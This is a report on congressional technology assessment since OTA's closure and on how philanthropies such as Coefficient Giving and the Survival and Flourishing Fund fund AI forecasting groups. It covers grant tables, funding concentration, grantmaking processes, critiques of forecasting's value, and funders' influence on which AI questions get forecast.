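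Alleged bias probably made the decision easier for Republicans who remembered the missile defense paper. Graves and Schuman rank resentment of the paper and the perception of a left-leaning staff well below the wish for a symbolic cut. The evidence supports their ranking. The Heritage Foundation had led the attack on the paper in 1984, but its witness in 1995 praised the office. Ten Republican senators also voted to keep the office, which they would hardly have done if they thought it worked for the other party.

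### The GAO's unit and the attempts at revival

Congress gradually gave some of the office's work to its auditor, the GAO. In 2001 it asked the GAO for a trial assessment and allowed up to $500,000 for it. The GAO reported in November 2002 on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. For a time, the Senate's spending committee wanted the GAO to do only assessments supported by the leaders of both chambers, a stricter requirement than a committee chair had faced under the old system.

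The GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than the number of reports OTA usually published in a single year, though OTA's total included shorter papers. In 2019 it created a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with plans to expand to 140 staff. After the GAO's general assessment of AI in 2018 and several on AI in medicine, the unit published one in April 2025 on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. That assessment found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water their systems use, and it listed policy options much as OTA used to.

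The unit is protected by being part of a large agency that Congress needs for other reasons, but it also works like an auditor. Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice in 2019, told Physics Today that the GAO is designed to look backward rather than assess what lies ahead.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it, and members have repeatedly tried to do so. The table lists the main attempts. *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* (Fairbrother, 2011) describes those made in 2010 and 2011 by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, and *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (Nextgov, 2018) reports the votes of 2017 and 2018.

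| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $30 million for a technology assessment center in the GAO | House rejected it, 252–115 |
| 2010 and 2011 | Restart OTA, with $2.5 million in the 2010 version | Both attempts failed |
| 2017 | Restart OTA | House rejected it, 236–191 |
| 2018 | Restart OTA with $2.5 million | House rejected it, 217–195 |
| 2019 | $6 million for OTA in the House's spending bill | The final law left it out |
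| 2026 | Create a Congressional Office of Technology | Introduced in the House on October 29 |

The 2018 vote was largely along party lines, unlike the votes of 1995. The office seems to have become a more partisan issue after it closed. In 2019 Congress gave the GAO more money instead, after a review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended building up the GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

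Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, sponsored the 2026 bill. It responds to the old complaint about speed by requiring the new office to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could staff it for up to a year at a time, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Two weeks is too short to convene a panel of people with opposing views and get outside review, so quick answers could not replace the old assessments. An engineer who expects to return to an AI company within a year would have a conflict of interest when assessing its products.

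The bill specifies no funding. On November 19, 2026, exactly 31 years after Clinton signed the closure into law, a coalition of think tanks and academics asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the office. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Restore the Office of Technology Assessment* (2026), cites pending decisions on AI, such as whether to override state laws and how to control chip exports. The signers argue that Congress depends on industry and executive agencies for technical facts, even though it is supposed to check both. Bartlett made nearly the same argument in 1963, but only about the government's own scientists.

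### Public assessment of AI

Other public bodies now assess AI, and the International AI Safety Report is closest to OTA's work in form. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its writing. About 30 countries have nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers decide the report's contents. Its editions of January 2025 and February 2026 summarize the evidence on the capabilities and risks of AI systems without recommending particular policies. The report also resembles OTA in that none of the many governments it serves depends on it.

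The UK AI Security Institute, which provides the report's secretariat, belongs to a government ministry. It tests AI models itself, whereas OTA's law barred that office from running laboratories or test facilities. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, so it still depends on their cooperation despite its public funding. Ministers also influence its agenda. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Governments also fund some assessment by outside organizations, such as METR and Epoch AI, through grants and contracts.

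## How a few philanthropies pay for AI forecasting

Epoch AI gets most of its money from gifts, though it also does some paid work for governments. Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project have also relied heavily on donors, and two funders account for much of what the four have received. The larger is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The smaller is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Both funders have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good.

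Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often estimate the probability that a grant will achieve a certain result, so that they can test their judgment later. The organization says it wanted to spread this practice, especially to people who evaluate risks from AI and biotechnology, where a bad judgment could be disastrous.

### The main grants

The table shows the dated grants of at least $700,000 from the two funders to the four organizations.

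| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Metaculus | Coefficient Giving | $5.5 million | Website and services |
| June 2022 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $2.0 million | General support |
| 2023 | Metaculus | Coefficient Giving | $3.0 million | Website |
| April 2023 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $6.9 million | General support |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | Coefficient Giving | $2.75 million | Website |
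| April 2024 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $4.1 million | General support |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | $10.1 million | General support |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $8.5 million | General support |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2.0 million | General support |
| 2025 | Metaculus | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.75 million | General support |
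| March 2026 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $2.7 million | Public data center tracker |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million | General support |

Open Philanthropy listed five grants to Metaculus, worth $11.9 million in all. Besides the three in the table, it gave $100,000 for an AI forecasting tournament and $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with human forecasters. In explaining the $5.5 million grant, it wrote that a better website would help both Open Philanthropy and its grantees plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

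The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, studies how to make forecasts more accurate and more useful for policy. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.08 million in two grants over three years, an average of $3.36 million a year, according to *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy also awarded a $75,000 prize for the institute's write-up of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. Two smaller grants, of $150,000 and $60,000, paid for a project with forecasters who disagree about AI and for an analysis of past forecasting competitions. Another $1.07 million over two years went to a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. In total, the institute has received at least $11.4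 million from Open Philanthropy.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

At Coefficient Giving, paid staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants to donors. The staff's judgment matters most in practice, but the money belongs to the donors. For example, Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records the $2.75 million grant on the foundation's website and repeats Open Philanthropy's reasons for recommending it.

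Coefficient Giving's forecasting team planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The team expected a typical grant to be between $100,000 and $1 million for a project of six months to two years. Applicants first sent a short outline. If the team liked it, a grant investigator asked for more information and worked with the applicant on the plan and final budget.

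The team judged each proposal by how likely it was to succeed and how much it could improve important decisions. It wanted forecasts that people could act on. For instance, a forecast of emissions with and without a particular carbon tax would help a government decide whether to adopt the tax. A rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45 to 60 percent would be less useful, because it might not give most people a reason to act differently. Applicants did better if they could show that people who make important decisions wanted their work.

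Applicants could discuss their proposals with the investigator and improve them, an advantage over a process that only accepts or rejects. But these discussions also let the investigator change a project before it began. Rejected applicants usually got no explanation.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

Tallinn's fund leaves much of the judgment to outside advisers, called recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve of them. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track about concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track about people AI might leave behind. Three of the twelve stayed anonymous.

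Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function rather than a vote. The function is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger. A recommender might value the first $200,000 for a small institute highly because it would keep a good researcher in her job, and the next $500,000 much less. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their estimates. Tallinn sets similar functions for how much he wants to defer to each recommender, and software uses all of these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money. Tallinn can then change the amounts and make grants that the process did not support.

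This "S-Process" tends to favor projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable. It suited the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*. That detailed and controversial scenario of rapid AI progress was published in April 2025. Main Track recommenders supported $1.53 million for the project, the Freedom Track added $361,000, and the Fairness Track gave nothing. The fund's software added another $144,000 based on its calculation of what an average recommender would have given. The total of $2.035 million was the largest recommendation the fund listed that year. An organization this controversial might have got much less if all three tracks had needed to agree.

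To be sure of consideration by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an applicant first has to win a smaller, faster "speculation grant" from someone chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. The fund pays most of these grants within a month of approval. Epoch AI received $195,000 from the fund in May 2026 and $451,000 that October, which is consistent with a speculation grant followed by a main-round grant.

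Twelve recommenders give the fund a wider range of opinions, but one person still provides the money. The recommenders know the field because many of them work in it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who served on the Main Track in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The institute received a recommendation for $1.6 million in the same round. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track, where neither man served. Still, such overlaps are hard to avoid when the same small group both seeks grants and advises on them.

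The fund tries to make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays part of a grant only if the organization raises money elsewhere. He pledged up to $500,000 to the AI Futures Project, one dollar for each outside dollar it raised by the end of June 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also grown. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.0 million for the late 2019 round and an expected $34.9 million for the 2025 round. For 2026, the fund planned to give $20–40 million across all its rounds, including new ones on climate change and animal welfare. In October 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI more than the $20 million at the low end of that range.

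### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI publishes the names of donors who have given at least $70,000, usually with dates and amounts. The table totals the gifts listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* as of November 2026.

| Donor | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
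| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96 percent of the money from donations with stated amounts. Its October 2026 grant accounts for 45 percent of the total. Without that month's gifts, its share would still be 93 percent.

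A concentration index combines all the shares in one number. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first donor's share of the total, written as a fraction, and n is the number of donors. With ten equal donors, each share is 0.1 and the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. With a single donor, the index is 1. For Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving's share adds 0.956² ≈ 0.914 to the index, and the other seven donors' shares together add about 0.0004. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For Epoch AI, that number is about 1.1. Counting Tallinn and his fund as one donor makes almost no difference.

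These totals cover more than four years, and the concentration varied during that time.

| Year | Donations with stated amounts | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2023 | $7.21 million | 98.6% | 0.97 |
| 2024 | $4.21 million | 98.1% | 0.96 |
| 2025 | $9.96 million | 86.1% | 0.75 |
| 2026 | $26.72 million | 97.6% | 0.95 |

In 2025, Tallinn, Govindaiah, Aschenbrenner, Sastry and Sentinel Bio, a funder concerned with biological risks, gave Epoch AI almost $1.4 million in total. In 2026, giving from donors other than Coefficient Giving fell by about half, while Coefficient Giving's tripled. The years are when donors gave the money, not when Epoch AI spent it, and a grant as large as Coefficient Giving's in 2026 may be meant to last several years.

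The list omits gifts below $70,000. It also omits a donation from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, which paid for a pilot project on open problems in mathematics in December 2025. Epoch AI does not state the amount. The missing donations are unlikely to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 90 percent, because they would have to total about $3.1 million. Without Schmidt Sciences, reaching that total would take at least 45 gifts.

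More importantly, the index leaves out Epoch AI's income from paid work, because Epoch AI names its clients but not what they paid. Those clients have included the UK government, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, the investment firm Bridgewater and OpenAI, which commissioned a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI says that grants and donations supply most of its funding, so Coefficient Giving must have provided at least 48 percent of its total income, even if paid work brought in almost as much as donations did. The true figure is probably well above that.

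Most of the money came with few formal restrictions. About $3.4 million of Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million was earmarked for the data center tracker, computing costs and improvements to the mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI lists the other 93 percent as general support. This gives it much more freedom than the Hudson Institute had under its early contracts. But Epoch AI depends on a single funder far more than Hudson did on the Office of Civil Defense, which supplied 30 percent of Hudson's early contracts by value.

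### The AI Futures Project's private donors

The AI Futures Project is funded by a different mix of sources. According to a September 2025 update to Manifund's *AI Futures Project* (2025), a fundraising appeal on a website for charitable projects, the project had just received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another $3.05 million from private donors, and the fund would match the next $500,000 in donations. The fund's own figure of $2.035 million is larger because it includes the matching pledge and a $95,000 speculation grant.

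Tallinn's fund therefore supplied 32 percent of the $4.49 million that the project reported, and private donors supplied 68 percent. The appeal includes neither the names nor the number of private donors, so outsiders cannot calculate the concentration index exactly. It would be about 0.10, almost all of it from Tallinn's fund, if many private donors gave small amounts, and about 0.56 if one donor gave nearly all of the private money.

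Even the higher figure is well below Epoch AI's. If the AI Futures Project lost Tallinn's support, it would still have two thirds of this money. But Epoch AI's readers at least know whose money to ask about, while the AI Futures Project's readers can't check whether a donor would gain from a forecast of rapid AI progress or from a law the project recommends.

The appeal also attracted smaller gifts, including one of $102. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, expected large funders to pay for most of it. He still gave some of his own money, partly because he thought independent donations would help diversify the project's funding. Such gifts can show that people value the work, but replacing the $4.49 million would take about 44,000 donations of $102.

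The project asked donors for general support for its team rather than money for particular activities. It had run about 30 exercises in which participants played governments and AI companies, and it might expand these, write new endings for its scenario or do something else. It sought $1.9–4.7 million to keep running through the end of 2026, depending on whether it hired as many as five more people. The $4.49 million nearly covered the top of that range but did not fund the project beyond 2026.

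### When a main funder fails or leaves

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed donors to AI forecasting how quickly a large funder can disappear. FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on the long-term future, and it soon became one of the biggest funders close to effective altruism. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had already received money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover earlier payments.

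When FTX collapsed, a forecasting organization could have lost its FTX money even if its work had displeased no one. The collapse had nothing to do with the organization's research, so editorial independence would not have protected that money. Having several donors would have helped only if they did not all depend on the same source of wealth.

Coefficient Giving cut back its forecasting funding in a more orderly way. It stopped accepting proposals for AI forecasting tools on February 7, 2026. On February 25, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned. It gave no reason in either notice. The fund became inactive on March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

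Some applicants had prepared proposals for a fund that was about to close. The large existing grantees were better protected. The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year grant dates from February 2025, so it should last until about early 2028. Epoch AI received $22.7 million more than six months after the Forecasting Fund closed, so Coefficient Giving was clearly still interested in measuring AI progress.

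The change matters more for Metaculus than for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel Coefficient Giving already funded through its AI program. Coefficient Giving's three largest grants to Metaculus were for a website that takes questions on many subjects, from elections to epidemics. Only the $532,400 for tournaments with language models came from the AI program. An organization that can describe its work as AI research can still apply there, but one that wants to improve forecasting in general now has to appeal to a fund with another purpose. Metaculus got $750,000 from Tallinn's fund in 2025, about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grant the year before.

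The Ford Foundation treated Futuribles similarly in 1967, when it let one grant end but remained willing to pay for other futures work. A funder can stay committed to a subject while it stops funding a particular organization or method, and people can lose their jobs as a result.

### Does forecasting deserve the money?

In spring 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent almost $100 million on it and thought that was enough to expect visible results. Donors to malaria prevention could point to about 200,000 lives saved, but the critic knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

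The critic accepted that funders should sometimes make risky bets in the hope of a large success, but said they should stop when a bet keeps failing. The critic thought forecasting had survived because effective altruists enjoyed it, since it feels productive and rewards people for being right when others are wrong. The critic also said that if forecasts were really useful, funders would spend most of their money on teams that answer important questions, not on websites and tools.

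Grant records support the last point in the case of Metaculus, where about 95 percent of the $11.9 million from Coefficient Giving was for the website. The point applies less well to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose grants mostly paid for research and for panels that answer particular questions. The critic also wrote that the institute had received tens of millions of dollars, but this may be too high, since the grants with known amounts total $11.4 million.

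The institute's chief executive replied at length, after pointing out his own interest. He shared many of the concerns and said that forecasting had fallen far short of what he once hoped. Experts and even superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, had often underestimated AI progress. But he said the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, although confidentiality prevented him from giving details. Its work had also appeared in the International AI Safety Report and other documents that policymakers read.

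He also objected to the comparison with malaria charities. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, or with research groups such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to count. Governments and philanthropies were spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so it made sense to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations were reliable.

Another participant answered that little of this defense would remain without the arguments about AI, so funders should judge forecasting as one kind of AI safety work and compare it with everything else they could pay for in that field. The chief executive broadly agreed. Coefficient Giving's decision to move its remaining forecasting grants to other funds has much the same effect, but the dispute didn't prompt it, because the funder had announced it in February. The critic welcomed the closure but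 still expected Coefficient Giving to give forecasting at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027.

The critic's demand for evidence of lives saved would count against nearly all policy research, including some that turns out to matter a great deal. But readers have to take the institute's most important successes on trust. Its chief executive said it had shared these cases mainly with its funders, who could judge their value. This is sensible when a funder is deciding whether to renew a grant, but everyone else has to rely on the opinion of a funder that has already spent millions of dollars on the work.

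His clearest public example has a related weakness, because the forecasts influenced a decision by the institute's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI models would soon master most existing benchmarks, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. Coefficient Giving has also commissioned research from the institute to guide its grants. A similar case from a government agency that had not paid for the forecasts would be more convincing.

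## How philanthropic funders influenced the questions AI forecasters asked

Coefficient Giving has often wanted forecasts for its own use. In the 2010s, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it had to decide how much to spend on the dangers of AI. That decision depended on when very powerful AI would arrive and what would happen then. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changed the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Open Philanthropy made AI a high priority partly because of that estimate, and later set up a team to check it. The same questions then appeared in contracts, tournaments and prizes for outside forecasters.

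### Research on the funder's own beliefs

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* announced a new line of work called "worldview investigations". Staff would pick debatable beliefs that strongly affected which causes the organization supported, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticize them. His example was the belief about 2036. He wrote that changing the staff's minds would be a major benefit of the work.

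The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the team in 2019 and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted to know when transformative AI would come, how quickly it would improve, how much it would speed up economic growth, and whether it would cause a catastrophe. He lists 11 main works on these subjects, including his own study of whether AI systems might seek power.

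Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

The team at Open Philanthropy wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted the organization could follow it and either accept it or point out the mistake. Carlsmith compares this to the public analyses of malaria nets by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, though he admits that the staff expected few readers to check the reasoning. Still, these reports were far easier to check than the Institute for the Future's reports to its corporate members. Their weakness was that one organization chose the questions, paid the researchers and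 used the answers.

Open Philanthropy also paid others for this kind of research. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records a $188,558 grant to Epoch AI for AI research. The grant has the same name as Open Philanthropy's own program.

### Tournaments under contract

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy signed a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for forecasts about machine learning. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended the contract. Metaculus first put a set of questions to some of its best forecasters and to AI safety experts on a separate part of its site, then opened a public tournament in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* describes the goal as a huge set of forecasts from which to build an accurate "map of the future of AI".

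Open Philanthropy paid another forecasting company, Hypermind, $121,124 in March 2021 to collaborate on the tournament. According to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, the forecasts would cover hardware and supercomputing, performance on benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. The funder's contract therefore set the themes, regardless of who wrote the individual questions.

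The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, including how many papers on a branch of machine learning would appear by a certain date and how much the stock market would value certain technology companies. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) doubted that all of the questions were informative about AI. One set concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on research progress.

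Open Philanthropy wanted to know about an event that might be decades away, but tournament questions need clear answers soon enough for prizes to be awarded. Forecasters therefore spent much of their effort on substitute questions. Prieto used the answers to study the forecasters' accuracy and bias, and does not mention any grant that changed because of the forecasts.

A smaller set of questions came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who also advised Open Philanthropy. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* explains that his research group commissioned forecasts on six questions. Four were about what AI would be able to do and two were about geopolitics, including one that compared the United States with China. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt compared the answers with forecasts from Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

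Open Philanthropy paid for Steinhardt's forecasts too, but it paid Hypermind directly. The payment was probably the $147,180 contract in Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, whose short description does not mention him. Someone later searched the grant records for Steinhardt's name and university, found nothing, and cited his forecasts as evidence from outside the funder's circle. Steinhardt corrected the mistake. Open Philanthropy did not usually publish its contracts, so the public record of what it commissioned is probably incomplete.

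### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Nick Beckstead, who first led the worldview investigations, later ran the FTX Future Fund. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its beliefs about AI. Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) set out three propositions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. They used AGI to mean, roughly, cheap AI that could do any human job.

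| Proposition | Fund's probability | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An entrant who moved one of the fund's probabilities to a set threshold would win $500,000. For the 2043 date and the risk of catastrophe, the prize was $1.5 million if the probability fell below 3 percent or rose above 75 percent. The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own. He and his colleagues expected the answers to affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

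The fund judged the entries itself and allowed no appeal. As a check, a panel of superforecasters could recommend smaller prizes for entrants whom the fund had wrongly passed over. Beckstead and colleagues conceded that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might be reluctant to call that spending a mistake. FTX collapsed before the contest closed, and Beckstead told entrants that the fund was very unlikely to pay.

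Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version of the contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six winners. It kept two of the questions, on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AGI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries.

Unlike most of Hudson's customers, both funders offered to pay people to tell them they were wrong, in either direction, but the funders chose the subject. In its announcement, the Future Fund named concentration of power and loss of control as its two core concerns about advanced AI. None of the three propositions covered concentration of power, so someone who proved that AI would let a small group seize a country could not have won one of the largest prizes for it.

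### Where grantees chose the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute had more freedom. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Schukraft writes that Open Philanthropy did not commission the tournament or give money specifically for it. But in October 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $275,000 to the University of Pennsylvania, where the institute's co-founder Philip Tetlock works, to plan a forecasting tournament. That grant may have paid for an early stage of the same project.

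In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. Its other known awards to the institute come to $11.4 million, for a total of almost $18 million. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", because the superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than its own staff.

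Open Philanthropy gave $1.07 million for the institute's later expert panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute publishes the results for anyone to use. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's February 2026 summary of when AI would beat the best human forecasters differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that question.

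By 2025 Coefficient Giving was looking for tools as well as answers. Its $8–10 million request for proposals on AI for forecasting invited applicants to suggest their own projects, such as software that breaks a vague question into parts that forecasters can measure. Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto wrote most of the request, with help from Lukas Finnveden, who had worked on the worldview investigations. Coefficient Giving also thanked people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project for suggestions, so organizations that might want grants also influenced the funder's plans.

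Tereick and Prieto thought some of the best proposals might come from people who disagreed with the funder about how likely or urgent global catastrophes were, but they still intended to favor projects that fitted the funder's priorities.

### Themes that got little attention

The table groups the main questions from these projects by theme.

| Theme | Questions | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival dates | When will transformative AI or AGI arrive? | Worldview investigations, both prize contests |
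| Capabilities | How will AI score on benchmarks, and how much computing power will it use? | Metaculus and Hypermind tournaments, Steinhardt's questions, existential-risk tournament, expert panel |
| Catastrophe | Will humanity lose control of AI or die out? | Worldview investigations, both prize contests, existential-risk tournament |
| Jobs and the economy | How will AI affect growth, company values and the wider economy? | Worldview investigations, Metaculus and Hypermind tournaments, expert panel |
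| Concentration of power | Could a small group use AI to seize power? How will the US and China compare? | Late worldview investigations, one of Steinhardt's questions |
| Local harms | Not a main theme | None |

The well-covered themes closely match the four hypotheses of 2019. Jobs get less attention than the table suggests, because most of the economic questions concern growth or share prices. The Future Fund defined AGI by its ability to replace workers, but asked only when AGI would arrive and whether it would escape control. But labor economists and statistical agencies study AI's effect on employment in many countries, so the subject does not depend on these funders.

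For years, there was little research on how AI could concentrate power. Tom Davidson and Finnveden, both from the worldview team, later wrote a study with Rose Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track also pays for work on the subject.

Local harms include a hiring program that rejects qualified people or a data center that strains a town's water supply. The Future Fund listed algorithmic bias among the serious problems AI was already causing, but offered no prize for forecasting it. The Government Accountability Office has assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI, and many academics study bias. Most of this work describes present harms, so there are still few forecasts of how those harms will develop.

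Little work on a question does not prove that funders steered forecasters away from it. People who worry about human extinction would probably study the arrival of AGI whoever paid them. In 2017, two years before Open Philanthropy started its worldview investigations, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute when they expected AGI. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

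### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks Open Philanthropy's answers did more damage than its choice of questions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he argued that the organization had wrongly believed that AGI was about 30 years away and that the chance of disaster was below 10 percent. He claimed that these beliefs controlled its grants and that it promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong with cases from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

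Yudkowsky's main evidence is his own recollection that Open Philanthropy staff told him the Cotra and Carlsmith reports represented its view, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted funding. If his memory is right, Open Philanthropy directly influenced the agenda, because an applicant would have had to spend its time arguing within the funder's framework. Yudkowsky also has a stake in the dispute, because MIRI wanted more money than it got.

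A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another grantee, remembers the opposite. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he says he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion and was frustrated when the person refused, for fear that grantees would fit their views to the funder's. Both accounts could be true, since different staff may have handled the problem differently.

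The same researcher agreed that "about 30 years" and "about 10 percent" were fair summaries of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. He and others denied that those beliefs determined its grants. A funder can think AI will probably take 30 years and still spend most of its money preparing for the possibility that it takes ten, because preparation would be most urgent in that case. By this account, Open Philanthropy would have made much the same grants for technical safety research if it had expected AI sooner.

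Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, made a similar argument. He said he had spent significant time considering what the organization should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader, who must know whether to buy a share and how to limit losses but doesn't need a full forecast of its price. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse, since many of them wanted less work on policy.

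But Karnofsky conceded part of the criticism about dates. In 2021 he had estimated a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060, and by late 2025 he thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. Others were less ready to call the old forecasts bad. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI very strictly, as AI that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. He still thought 2050 was a reasonable median estimate for AI that met that definition.

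The replies about technical research are persuasive, though they come mostly from people who made or received the grants. The replies are less persuasive about public warnings. Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10 percent chance of sinking within the week while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats. A funder that expected AGI within ten years might have paid for a much more forceful public campaign. The former grantee said he did not know how Open Philanthropy treated proposals for such campaigns, and did not recall many that were ready to fund in 2020.

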